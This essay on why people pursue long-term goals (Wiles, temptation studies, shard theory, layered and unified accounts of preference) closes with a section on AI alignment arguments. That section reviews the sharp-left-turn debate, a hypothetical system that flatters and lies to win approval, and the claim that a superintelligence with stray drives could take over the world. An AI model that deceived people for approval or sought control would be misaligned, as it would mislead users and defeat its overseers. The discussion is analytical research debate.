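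Many people who fast completely say that their hunger fades after the first few days, so a striker may have less appetite to resist than a dieter. Loyalty to the other prisoners and fear of shame must also have helped the strikers persist. Several men came off the 1981 strike alive, some because their families approved medical treatment once they were unconscious. Even so, the strikers' demands explain why a man would starve himself for 60 days, which no response to food can explain.

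### Intentions that settle later choices

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of larger plans that are still incomplete. Forming an intention settles a question, so the person can stop weighing it up and start reasoning from the answer. This is more realistic than the simple version of goal pursuit, which implies that people work out the best action afresh every morning. Someone who did that for seven years would waste a great deal of time, and one bad week could end the project.

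Once our trainee has decided on surgery, she thinks about how to pass the next examination rather than asking each week whether she should be a family doctor. She turns down a holiday that would clash with the examination without comparing the two careers again. Her plan leaves out many details, which she fills in as she goes.

Bratman's *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017) describes a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law. The student keeps the plan to earn a degree but changes the plan for how to earn it. Bratman thinks sticking with criminal law would just be stubbornness if the student had conclusive reasons to switch. Wiles's changes of method fit this description well.

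If intentions work like this, people should sometimes keep to a goal when a fresh calculation would favour another. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, tested this with 50 students in China. Each student moved a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally distant restaurants, in as few steps as possible. Now and then the figure drifted to a neighbouring square, apparently at random. In the tenth and last round, when a student first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the researchers made the figure drift the opposite way, which left the other restaurant two steps closer.

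Thirty-five of the 50 students still went to the restaurant they had first headed for, whereas a program that chose the best move at each step did so in none of its 50 runs.

The students stuck to a decision about where to go, and still had to work out how to get there from a new position. By the logic of outcome devaluation this looks like habit, since their behaviour did not follow the change in value. But they can't have had a habit of going to that restaurant, because the layout varied between rounds and they had picked their destination only a few moves earlier. The result fits Bratman's version of goal pursuit, though it conflicts with the simple formula. Only two steps were at stake, so the students might well have changed their minds if the loss had been larger.

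In another of the experiments, people at a crossroads chose between two equally good paths, one that led to a single restaurant and one that kept two restaurants within reach. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the path to a single restaurant. Like the smokers who put their savings at risk, these people gave up an option, although here nothing was tempting them to change course.

### When to give up on a goal

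In real projects, people have better alternatives than a restaurant two steps closer, and the more work they have done, the more they lose by switching. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) studied this with a fishing game in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*. Thirty people filled nets with octopus, crab or fish, and earned a reward only for a full net. A net could hold only one kind, so anyone who switched lost what they had collected.

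Suppose a net holds 20 animals and has eight octopuses in it. The supply of octopus falls to two per turn while the supply of crab rises to five. Filling the rest of the net with octopus would take six more turns, while emptying it and filling it with crab would take four, so a player who looks ahead should switch to crab.

A model that simulated future supplies in this way matched people's choices better than simpler rules did, so people were evidently looking ahead. But they kept to their current goal for longer than was best according to the model, and the fuller the net, the longer they over-persisted. As the net filled, better offers elsewhere lost their influence on people's choices faster than collapses in the current supply did. In a separate task, people remembered a symbol's position more accurately if it stood for what they were currently collecting. People with a stronger memory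 bias of this kind also tended to persist longer (a correlation of 0.50).

Holton and colleagues suggest that pursuing a goal narrows attention to it. They also tested 23 patients with brain damage. The five with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were more willing to switch goals and filled nets faster than the other patients. Five patients are too few to settle what this area does, but the finding fits the idea that commitment is something the brain adds to its calculation of which option is best.

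People may also persist by following a simpler rule that doesn't involve looking ahead. In *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025), players collected sets of seven tokens showing cats, hats or cars. One kind was easier to get than the others for 30 rounds at a time, and then the odds changed. Players kept their tokens when they switched sets, so switching lost them no progress. They still tended to favour the set they had made most progress on, even when another would have been quicker to complete. Telling them the odds, though not which kind was the easy one, reduced this tendency but didn't remove it.

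Aenugu and O’Doherty explain the choices with a quantity they call momentum:

momentum = progress so far × current rate of success

Say a player needs seven cats or seven hats, and has five cats, with a 20% chance of another each round, and one hat, with an 80% chance of another. On average, finishing the cats will take 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 more rounds and finishing the hats 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5, so a planner collects hats. But momentum, the fraction already collected times the chance of another, is 5/7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the cats and 1/7 × 0.8 = 0.11 for the hats, so a player who follows momentum stays with the cats. A model based on momentum explained people's choices better than a model of forward planning.

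This supports the heuristic-bundle model, because a rule about past progress can produce years of persistence without any forecast. But the rule still needs a goal, since progress has to be towards something. In the game, the screen showed how many of the seven slots were full, whereas a mathematician who doesn't know how much of a proof remains has no such number to multiply.

### Desires that interrupt a goal

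People with long-term goals also have to deal with everyday desires, such as wanting lunch. In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) gave 205 adults beepers for a week and collected 7,827 reports of desires. When the beeper sounded, people reported whether they wanted something, how strongly they wanted it, whether it conflicted with another goal, whether they had tried to resist and whether they had given in.

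According to In-Mind's *Yielding to temptation*, people felt some desire about half the time they were awake, but only roughly a third of these desires conflicted with their other goals. People failed to suppress about one in six of the conflicting desires.

The rates differed by type of desire. *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* (Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister, 2012) found that people tried to resist 44% of their desires to eat, and ate anyway in 22% of those cases. They tried to resist 61% of their desires to sleep, and slept anyway in 15% of those cases.

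These figures are self-reported, and people who gave in to a desire may not admit that they had tried to resist it. Still, people usually succeeded when they defended a goal against a desire. Dieters do worse over several years, but giving in one time in six can be enough to ruin a diet, while it does very little harm to work on a mathematical proof.

### Curiosity, status, praise and routine

A defender of the heuristic-bundle model can explain all the facts about Wiles without a goal that lasted 31 years. Wiles loved puzzles as a child and made up his own at home. Curiosity could have kept him at his desk, and routine could have brought him back each day. He also had smaller successes. He compares research to exploring a dark mansion, where he stumbles around one room for six months, finds the light switch, and moves on to the next. If each small success was rewarding, several years of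 them might have produced a proof.

Parts of his story support this reply. He set Fermat aside when it looked like a way to waste a career, and took it up again when it had become respectable. There is also experimental evidence that other people make us persist. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, repeated the restaurant game in four settings, with 50 new people in each:

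| Setting | Kept to the first restaurant |
|---|---|
| Alone in a private room | 56% |
| Alongside a computer player they took for a person | 88% |
| Alongside another person | 92% |
| With someone sitting behind them, reading a book | 86% |

Nobody praised the players for persisting, and it made their results worse. They may have felt that changing course in public would look weak. A surgical trainee who has told her family, friends and several professors that she will be a surgeon has a much larger audience than one person with a book. But more than half the players persisted in the private room, and Wiles deliberately worked without an audience for seven years.

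People probably do much of the daily work in a long project by routine. Wenzel et al. (2026) note in *Beyond resistance* that people with high self-control are not necessarily better at resisting a desire in the moment, but report fewer conflicts between their desires and their goals. One explanation is that their habits keep them away from temptation. For example, a student who always revises in the library doesn't have to resist the television at home. The routine explains how she keeps revising, but she may well have chosen the library because she wanted to pass, in which case the routine is part of her plan.

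The reply is less able to explain the direction of the work. Hundreds of other problems, many of them easier, could also have satisfied Wiles's curiosity and won him praise. He also proved the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture only for a class of elliptic curves that includes every curve a solution to Fermat's equation could produce. Other mathematicians completed the rest by 2001. Once Wiles had reached his goal of proving Fermat's Last Theorem, he had a reason to stop, even though curiosity about the conjecture or a wish for credit would have given him reasons to continue. He may also have been exhausted.

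Andrew Wiles told NOVA that no other problem would mean the same to him as Fermat's Last Theorem. If he had valued it only for the puzzles and praise it brought him, another hard problem should have been able to replace it.

### Old categories for new goals

Tooby and Cosmides raise a different objection, about where goals come from. They agree that planning has let humans live in new ways and new places, but deny that it frees anyone from the evolutionary past. A planner has to recognise when she has reached a goal, tell whether she is getting closer, and sort each situation into a kind she knows how to handle. They argue that the categories and cues for doing this must ultimately come from conditions our ancestors faced repeatedly. A completely new situation would fit no category, so a person could respond to it correctly only by luck.

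In their view, mechanisms that seem to cope with novelty are responding to something familiar in it, though the familiar part can be quite abstract. For example, an animal might treat anything as a predator if it makes others of its species shriek and run away, whatever it looks like.

Wiles explained that Fermat's Last Theorem appealed to him at the age of ten because it looked simple enough for a child to understand, yet the great mathematicians had all failed to solve it. He might have recognised a challenge that had defeated people he admired. An evolved interest in contests or prestige could respond to such a challenge, even though nothing in the ancestral environment resembled an elliptic curve.

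This may be right about why Fermat's Last Theorem appealed to Wiles, but the theory is hard to test unless someone names the category in advance. A category broad enough to include the theorem, such as "a problem that others have failed to solve", also includes climbing Everest, so it can't explain why Wiles studied elliptic curves rather than took up mountaineering. To explain that, we need his beliefs about what would lead to a proof, which he learned from Ribet's work rather than inherited.

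The argument is stronger against the idea that there is no limit to what people can come to want. Long projects usually offer something people have a drive for, such as status, company, safety or the care of children. If many people worked privately for decades towards goals unconnected to any such drive, that would count against Tooby and Cosmides. Wiles isn't a clear example, because anyone who proved Fermat's Last Theorem was certain to become famous.

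### After praise and progress stop

If praise and small successes sustain a project, the work should fade when they end, as a learned response does when it is no longer rewarded. Someone pursuing a goal should carry on for as long as it seems possible and worth the effort. They should stop promptly if they learn that the goal is impossible, even if the work is going well.

Wiles's situation came close to the first of these tests after the gap appeared in his proof. Praise had given way to embarrassment, and for months he made almost no progress. In Aenugu and O'Doherty's formula, momentum falls to zero when the rate of success does, however much a person has already achieved, but Wiles kept working.

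The test was confounded because other mathematicians were waiting for the repaired proof, and giving up would have meant failing in public, which the restaurant game suggests is a strong reason to persist. By late summer 1994 Wiles was ready to stop, but Taylor persuaded him to try for another month. He found the solution while trying to understand why his method had failed, which sounds a lot like curiosity. His seven years of private work are better evidence that he didn't need praise, but he was making progress in those years, so he never lacked praise, progress and an audience all at once.

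A proper study would follow many people through long projects, starting before anyone knew who would succeed. It would record how much praise each person received, how much progress they made, and how likely they thought they were to succeed. If goals sustain the work, people should be more likely to quit when they become less confident of success, even if praise and progress have not changed, and people who are stuck but still hopeful should look for new methods.

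### How often people give up

People tell Wiles's story because he succeeded. Many others tried to prove the theorem and failed. In 1908 a German academy offered a large prize for a proof and received 621 attempts within the first year. A famous success shows that someone can pursue one goal for decades, but not how common this is.

People often give up ordinary goals early. John Norcross and Dominic Vangarelli followed 200 Americans who had made New Year's resolutions in the 1980s. After one week 77% were keeping them, and after two years 19% were. Among those who succeeded, 53% had slipped at least once, and the average number of slips over the two years was 14.

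Deciding to change still seems to matter. In 2002 Norcross and colleagues compared 159 people who had made a resolution with 123 who had a similar problem and wanted to change but had made no resolution. After six months, 46% of those who had made a resolution reported continuous success, compared with 4% of the others. A resolution is an intention in Bratman's sense, and his account would predict roughly this result. But the researchers did not assign people to make resolutions, and people who felt ready to change were probably more likely to make one.

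Resolutions are often about smoking or weight, so keeping them means resisting a drive. People stick to careers somewhat better. The Council of Graduate Schools reported in 2008 that about 57% of doctoral students at a group of North American universities had finished within ten years. Zain Khoushhal and colleagues (2017) combined studies of general surgery trainees and estimated that 18% left their programmes.

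A goal pursuer should drop a goal that turns out to demand more than it is worth, so giving up is not in itself evidence for a heuristic bundle. It matters how people give up. Someone who has sworn off cigarettes and smokes one at a party has usually learned nothing new about smoking. The trainees who left in the surgical studies, by contrast, had learned what a surgeon's life is like. They commonly gave the hours and way of life as the reason, and many moved to another specialty, which meant finding another post, applying for it and starting training again.

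## What the human cases share and where they differ

In the six cases, people differed in what they knew about the change and in how far they adjusted to it:

| Case | What was new | Did people know? | Did behaviour adjust? | Model it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraception | Sex without conception | Yes | Yes, to fit the number of children people wanted | Goal pursuit, though not of fitness |
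| Exaggerated cues | Altered features, images on screens | Usually | Actions often did, feelings much less | Heuristics for the feeling |
| Ultra-processed food | Soft, energy-dense food | Partly | Little during a meal, and for a time when dieting | Heuristics for appetite, goal pursuit in dieting |
| Tobacco and other drugs | Chemicals that act directly on reward | Mostly | Partly, and more when someone paid | Goal pursuit in the service of a drive |
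| Laboratory habits | An outcome that had lost its value | Yes | Usually at once | Goal pursuit, with brief lapses |
| Long projects | Goals that no ancestor had | Yes, when a method failed | Methods changed, the goal stayed | Goal pursuit |

Most smokers understand cigarettes about as well as most couples understand the pill, so knowledge alone doesn't explain who adjusted. What the knowledge is about matters more. People acted quickly on news about how to get something, such as Ribet's result on elliptic curves or the message that the warehouse for gold was full, but news that something they craved was bad for them left the craving in place. So what people want often follows old cues, even though they often plan flexibly how to get it.

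The pattern has exceptions. Participants in the feeding trials ate hundreds of extra calories without planning anything, and proving Fermat's Last Theorem is a goal with no obvious old cue. Researchers also chose most of these cases because they were striking, so the number of rows in the table that favour each view is not a good measure of the evidence for it.

People's use of contraception shows that fitness is not one of the ends they pursue. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, although our ancestors could have wanted as many grandchildren as possible without any theory of genes.

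### Shard theory and the juice example

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory in 2022, partly to learn how AI systems might acquire values. They took the name from the phrase "shard of desire" in Yudkowsky's essay. In their view, people inherit some crude reward circuits, and a lifetime of rewards builds everything else they value. Each value is a shard, which influences decisions when certain contexts trigger it. The theory assumes that most of the cortex starts without specific content, that it learns by predicting what it will sense next, and that reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before it.

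Shard theory's main example is a baby who likes juice. She gets some in her mouth, her taste buds detect sugar, and the reward strengthens whatever she was doing just before, such as reaching for a juice pouch. The next time she sees a pouch, she is more likely to reach for it. At this stage, her "juice shard", the learned tendency to seek juice, is little more than a reflex.

Meanwhile she is learning how her surroundings work, so she knows there is a pouch behind her even when she can't see it. If that thought leads her to turn round and crawl, and she gets juice, the reward strengthens the thought as well. Eventually the shard also influences her planning, making her more likely to carry out a plan that she expects to end in juice. She now has a concept of juice and wants it, but she need not want the reward signal, since she doesn't know it exists.

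Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for plans. One simple way to write this is

support for a plan = sum over shards of (activation × strength of preference for the plan)

where activation depends on the context. Suppose our trainee surgeon has a biscuit shard that favours buying biscuits with a strength of 5, and a health shard that favours not buying them with a strength of 4:

| Context | Biscuit shard | Health shard | Support for buying | Support for not buying |
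|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a list on Sunday | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Passing the machine on Wednesday | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 |

She makes opposite choices even though neither shard's preference has changed. While the health shard is in control, she can also plan against the other shard, for instance by taking a route that avoids the machine. The theory therefore accounts for the people who paid for software to block pornography or staked their savings on not smoking.

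Pope and Turner expect a person's shards to share one model of the world rather than act as separate minds, and they think most shards pursue goals in no more sophisticated a sense than a thermostat does.

### Objections from genetics

Critics who know the literature on behaviour genetics object that genes affect far more than a few crude reward circuits. Their evidence comes mostly from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, and both kinds usually share a home. Researchers can therefore estimate heritability, the proportion of the variation in a population that goes with genetic differences, as

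heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins).

If identical twins' political attitudes correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4, heritability is 0.4. The shared home accounts for another 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 comes from experiences the twins did not share and from measurement error. Tinca Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined twin studies of 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 0.49. The heritability of political values is around 0.4, and religious and moral values are also heritable to some degree. For most traits, the shared home seems to matter little.

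This doesn't refute shard theory, because shard theory doesn't claim that parents build their children's values by rewarding them. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that learned values should be heritable, because people inherit different reward systems and so learn to value different things. Parents have little control over this. They may praise a child a few times a day, often for the wrong thing, whereas a child who enjoys defiant thoughts may get a small reward for each one, perhaps 3,000 times a day. As adults, people try out new places, jobs and friends, and settle into whatever suits them, which would also explain why the effects of upbringing tend to fade.

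Genes can have an even less direct effect. A child who inherits a small, weak body has more reason to fear aggressive people, and may learn to be anxious without having any gene for anxiety.

Byrnes's reply is convincing about heritability, but it gives the inherited reward system a larger role in shaping motivation. If small differences in that system can lead one person towards piety and another towards politics, it may not be as crude as Pope and Turner suppose.

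A separate argument for simple inherited motives is that each brain learns its own concept of death and stores it in a place that can't be predicted, so the genes can't attach fear directly to it. *The Co-Evolution of Concepts and Motivation* draws almost the opposite conclusion, that evolved motives must come with evolved concepts, because an inherited fear of predators would be useless to an animal that could not tell what a predator was.

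The gull chicks' inborn pecking at a red patch suggests a compromise, since genes can evidently connect a response to a simple visual feature. But a red patch is much easier to specify than death, and nobody has found an inborn response to anything so abstract.

A result with rats is harder for shard theory to explain. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to shrink from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state these rats had never been in. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and sniffed and nibbled it. They had not yet tasted salt in their new state, so no reward had ever strengthened this approach. It seems that an inborn drive raised the value of salt, and the rats approached the lever because they had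 already learned that it signalled salt.

### An objection from neuroscience

Another criticism is that, although rewards do make behaviour depend on context, shard theory describes only one kind of human learning. Brian Anderson and colleagues (2016) had people search for coloured circles, and some colours earned them money. The colours that had earned money kept catching people's attention, as a shard should, and the effect was stronger in people whose brains released more dopamine. But people can also direct their attention on purpose, as when a student makes herself listen to a dull lecture. Maurizio Corbetta and Gordon Shulman (2002) proposed that the brain uses one network to direct attention on purpose and another to interrupt it when something important happens nearby.

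People also acquire goals by imitating others and by being told things. Our trainee may have decided on surgery after a neighbour described an operation, though she had never been rewarded for anything surgical. A shard theorist can answer that the neighbour only changed her beliefs, and that surgery attracted her because she already had shards for helping people and for being admired. That may well be true, but someone could say the same about almost any career, so the answer has little content unless the theorist can identify her shards before she chooses. Tooby and Cosmides face the same difficulty with their ancestral categories.

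Conscious thought overrides conditioned behaviour more often than the criticism suggests. In the laboratory tests of habit, people usually dropped a response they had practised thousands of times as soon as they learned that it earned nothing.

### Drives that set ends for a planner

In a layered account, drives or emotions determine what a person wants, and a planner works out how to get it. The philosopher Kim Sterelny developed an influential version in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). Spurrett describes and criticises it in *The Natural History of Desire* (2015).

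Sterelny begins with beliefs. The simplest animals respond to a single cue, the way a cockroach runs from a puff of air. That makes them easy to exploit, and some predatory fireflies copy the mating flashes of other species to eat the males that arrive. Animals that face deception do better by combining cues. A reed warbler judges whether an egg is a cuckoo's by its size, colour, shape and time of appearance, and by whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. When an animal combines cues and can use the result in several ways, it has something like a belief.

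Sterelny denies that the same argument applies to desires. No part of the body gains by deceiving another, so selection should make internal signals such as thirst clear and reliable. An animal could manage with a set of drives and a fixed order of priority. He argues that an animal that feels thirst can still gain from preferences about drinks. Preferences represent goals, and an animal can learn and rank them. They free it from acting on immediate feelings and let it deal with needs its ancestors never had. He thinks humans have acquired such preferences but are very unlikely to have replaced their drives completely.

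Spurrett objects that signals inside the body can mislead even when nothing is trying to deceive. Artificial sweeteners, for example, set off receptors whose function is to detect sugar. Even an accurate signal doesn't determine what an animal should do. If it is cold, it could shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer, and each has different drawbacks and risks. Being eaten once is much worse than often being slightly hungry. Spurrett concludes that animals need a general sense of how rewarding each action is likely to be, and that planning consists of applying this sense to imagined outcomes.

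His version fits the human cases better than a fixed order of priority does. When opioid users could earn either morphine or money, raising the payment made them work less for a low dose of morphine but not for a high dose. If they had followed a fixed order, they would have favoured the drug at both doses or at neither.

### Why it can pay to represent a goal

Planning takes time and a large brain, so a layered account has to explain why selection favoured it. Armin Schulz, in *The benefits of rule following* (2013), finds Sterelny's explanation unclear and offers one based on memory. An animal that runs on reflexes has to store a separate connection between each situation and the right response. It could avoid storing most of these connections if it could consult an explicit representation of what it ought to do.

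An animal might need 120 stored responses to find food in 30 kinds of place in each of four seasons. If one of its foods becomes poisonous, every response that led to that food has to change. An animal that instead represents the goal of getting safe food has to change only one belief, though it must work out what to do each time. Schulz does not claim that representing goals is always worthwhile. In a later summary, *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, he describes the benefits as easier adjustment to change and more efficient use of the nervous system.

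A mathematical model gives a similar result for social behaviour. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* finds that if individuals only ever play one game, a penalty for complexity favours a fixed action. If they play many different games, and the penalty for each response tailored to a particular game is large enough, selection favours individuals who maximise a general measure of what they want. In the simplest terms, if each tailored response carries a penalty c and a general planner carries a penalty K, the planner has the smaller total penalty when there are more than K/c situations.

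These arguments explain why an animal might represent some goal, but not why the goal would be food or company when selection favours fitness. In *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) imagines evolution as a designer, while warning that evolution has no purposes. The designer could give its agent a list of instructions, but there are far too many situations to list, and when something unexpected happened the agent would behave like an old video game character walking into a wall. Or the designer could have the agent work out how every possible action would affect its reproductive success, but no brain could do this in the time available.

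A less demanding design makes the agent enjoy proxies such as food, warmth and sex, and leaves it to work out how to get them. The agent can then tell within minutes whether it has succeeded.

Layered accounts explain food and drugs best. They do less well with Andrew Wiles or the hunger strikers, since there is no drive for number theory and the strikers acted against a very strong drive. A defender can add more drives. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes says the brain has dozens of innate rewards, some of which come from a proposed circuit for compassion and spite. A wish for his comrades' respect could help a man to starve himself. But as the drives multiply and combine with learning, a layered account becomes hard to distinguish from shard theory. The remaining disagreement is about how much of what people value is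 inherited rather than learned.

### One complex set of preferences

Many economists would say there is no need to divide a person into parts. In a unified account, a person has a single set of preferences, which may be very complicated, and does whatever best satisfies them. The surgeon likes health, biscuits, sleep and respect, and trades them off against one another.

Some utility function will fit almost any behaviour after the fact. If we assign 1 to whatever a person did at each moment and 0 to everything else she could have done, she has maximised her utility all her life. The same is true of a jewel beetle trying to mate with a beer bottle. Because such a function is built from what they have already done, it doesn't predict what they will do next.

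A unified account therefore has to predict choices that nobody has yet observed. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1988) tried to do this for addiction. They modelled addicts as people with stable preferences who know that using a drug now will make them want it more later. Such people should cut down as soon as they expect the price to rise, and several studies of cigarette sales seemed to confirm this. But Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst (2004) applied the usual statistical method to other goods and found that milk, eggs and oranges also appeared to be rationally addictive, apparently because the method detects a pattern that many sales figures share.

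Economists can also test whether a person's choices contradict one another. Someone who buys biscuits when apples cost the same, and next week buys apples when they cost more than biscuits, can't have had the same preferences both times. Syngjoo Choi and colleagues (2014) gave more than a thousand Dutch adults 25 decisions about dividing money between two accounts, with different prices each time. On average, people's budgets would have had to be about 12% smaller to remove the contradictions. The participants were therefore fairly consistent, but their choices didn't involve cravings or a change of surroundings.

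An economist can always explain away a contradiction in someone's choices by saying that an apple on a day when the person feels ill is a different good from an apple on any other day. This is sometimes reasonable, but if it is allowed without limit, no two choices are ever comparable and the test can't fail.

Self-control seems to count heavily against the unified account, since someone with one set of preferences has no reason to pay to remove an option. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001) found a way round this by including the effort of resisting temptation in the preferences themselves. In their model,

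value of a set of options = highest (u + v) among them − highest v among them

where u is how good an option is apart from temptation, and v is how tempting it is. Say an apple has a u of 5 and a v of 0, and a biscuit has 2 for both. With only the apple available, the value is 5. With both available, she still picks the apple, because 5 + 0 is more than 2 + 2, but the value falls to 5 − 2 = 3. She would give up as much as 2 to have the biscuits taken away, even though she would not have eaten them.

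That prediction is surprising, and Séverine Toussaert (2018) tested it by giving people a tedious task during which they might be able to give up some earnings to read a tempting story. Between a quarter and a third preferred not to have the story available even though they expected to resist it, and almost all of those who then faced the temptation did resist. This result supports the unified account. But that account explains less about why the story or the biscuit was tempting. It has to take v as given, whereas a layered account would lead us to look for a drive, and shard theory for a history of reward.

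### Observations that would separate the accounts

The heuristics and goal accounts make different predictions about a person who wants different things in different places. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for the following week and let them choose again when the day came. The workers chose far more unhealthy snacks on the day than they had in advance. They also chose more unhealthy snacks in advance if they were hungry when asked.

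The effect of hunger fits a layered account, because a present drive altered a plan for the future. But the main result is compatible with all three accounts. Under shard theory, food close at hand would activate a different shard, and under a unified account, a snack now and a snack next week would be different goods.

A better test would hold bodily state constant and vary the history of reward. Researchers could give people an unfamiliar sweet drink in one room and plain water in another for several weeks, then offer them the drink in each room when they were equally thirsty and hungry. Shard theory predicts they would want it more in the room where they used to get it. A simple layered account predicts little difference. A unified account does too, unless its defenders had said beforehand that the room was part of the good people were pursuing.

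Drugs that reduce appetite allow the reverse test, because they change a person's drive while leaving their history the same. Suppose someone who usually eats popcorn at the cinema starts taking semaglutide. If their wish for popcorn weakens as quickly there as in a place where they have never eaten it, that would favour a layered account. If the wish stays strong at the cinema until they have eaten popcorn at several films without enjoying it, that would favour shard theory. Trials so far have not compared places in this way.

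The accounts also differ on what should happen when people reflect on their contradictions. If someone has one set of preferences and sometimes misapplies it, she should recognise a contradiction as a mistake and correct it. The corrected choice should then predict what she does later. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then showed them where their choices between gambles had broken those rules. Many revised their choices to follow the rules. But in a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974), most people who had broken one such rule kept their choice after reading an argument for the rule.

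Gambles on paper are an easy case for reflection, because people don't crave lottery tickets with particular odds. Under both shard theory and layered accounts, reflection should work less well on a desire that a cue or a drive brings back. If the surgeon were shown her shopping list and her receipt from the machine and asked which she stands by, she would probably choose the list. If she also stopped buying biscuits on Wednesday nights, that would support the unified account, though most dieters don't manage such a change.

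## Whether evolution or human learning resembles AI training

Natural selection favoured fitness, but it produced people who want sweets, children, respect and proofs of theorems. Some AI researchers see this as a warning, because developers also shape AI systems by their results. Others think AI training is much more like learning in a child's brain than like evolution, and they expect different results from it.

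Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, by doing arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a language model, developers first make it predict the next word in a very large amount of text. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developers then train the model on conversations and tasks to make it more likely to give the kinds of answers that people or automatic checks score highly. Because they reward behaviour rather than writing motives into the weights, they have to work out afterwards what the system is aiming at, if anything.

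### The argument from evolution

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a well-known version of the warning in 2022. He and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument has five steps:

1. Over many generations, selection favoured genes that raised inclusive fitness.
2. The resulting people wanted food, sex, children and company. In the surroundings of the time, these wants led to high fitness, and nobody had a concept of fitness to pursue.
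3. People later became able to understand fitness and to plan for it. They did not adopt it as their goal, but used their new abilities to get what they already wanted, with inventions such as condoms and ice cream.
4. Shaping a system by how well it achieves X can therefore produce a system that wants other things, which happened to go with X at the time.
5. Developers shape AI systems by results too. A system trained for X may therefore not want X, and this may only show once it is capable enough to have new options.

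Byrnes (2025) reviews the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and quotes both men at length. Soares uses "sharp left turn" to mean the dangerous moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields. He argues that the good behaviour people had praised earlier will "predictably fail to generalize with the capabilities".

Yudkowsky explains why abilities should carry over to new situations better than motives do. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training corrects the error. But a system whose motives differ slightly from what its trainers intended can score just as well in every training case, so training doesn't correct them.

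Suppose people rate a system's answers to 1,000 questions, preferring the honest answer to 990 of them but being fooled by a flattering falsehood on the other ten. A system that aims at honesty wins their approval 990 times, while one that aims at approval wins it 1,000 times. The two scores are nearly the same, and the less honest system gets the higher one. If both systems later advise people who are fooled by flattery half the time, the one that aims at approval will lie in half its answers, while the other will remain honest.

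The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, reads Yudkowsky and Soares's book as adding the prediction that current methods will produce a messy set of strange drives that happened to earn high scores in training. On this view, a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) with such drives could take over the world and turn it into whatever it most wanted, which would contain almost nothing that people value.

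This prediction uses both models of motivation. Training produces a bundle of drives, each because it improved performance, and a very capable planner then works to satisfy them. The prediction resembles the layered account of people, except that nobody knows in advance what the drives will be.

The human case shows that shaping a system very hard for one result does not guarantee that it will want that result. Byrnes accepts evolution as an example of this, but thinks learning processes vary too much to predict in detail how one will turn out from how another did. We also can't infer from a single case how often this happens.

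In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the argument, the optimist objects that developers train networks for very specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for. This is good evidence about conditions like those in training, but weaker evidence about new ones, since our ancestors also did well by the standard of fitness before their surroundings changed.

### Evolution as the designer of a learner

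As Pope (2022) points out in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, evolution worked on the learning process and the reward circuitry. It never adjusted anyone's wants directly. If we know how a person learns, what her brain rewards and what she has lived through, we learn nothing more about what she values from the fact that selection favoured fitness.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, shows how different the two processes are in scale. If a brain makes only two small adjustments a second, then over a generation of 20 years it makes

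2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

adjustments. In most species, this learning disappears when the animal dies, and evolution then takes a single step. Humans pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, that is about 126,000 adjustments per generation against evolution's one. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than evolution, and that this explains the human leap in ability.

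AI developers don't throw away billions of steps of learning whenever they slightly change a design, so Pope expects no leap of the same kind. He accepts that AI could still advance quickly, for instance by doing AI research, but thinks people could study that process as it happened. He compares drawing lessons from evolution to studying the crashes of a carmaker that used landmines as hubcaps. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he also objects to using evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI.

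One of those aspects is motivation. Soares's argument treats people as a system that learned in one environment and then acted in another. But people alive today learned what to want during their own lifetimes, not in the Pleistocene. A child who grows up around sweets learns to want them by eating them. Pope therefore describes ancestral and modern people as separate training runs of the same system on different data, so it would be unsurprising if they turned out differently.

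This is right about childhood, but people also meet new things as adults. Someone who first gambles online at fifty did most of his learning without it, so his case is closer to that of an AI trained in one environment and used in another.

Pope's other objection is that evolution cannot correct someone who starts learning the wrong thing during their lifetime. A reader's summary below Pope's *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* applies this to ice cream. Ice cream did not exist in the ancestral environment, so selection could not penalise a taste for it, whereas developers can penalise unwanted behaviour in an AI, at least when they notice it.

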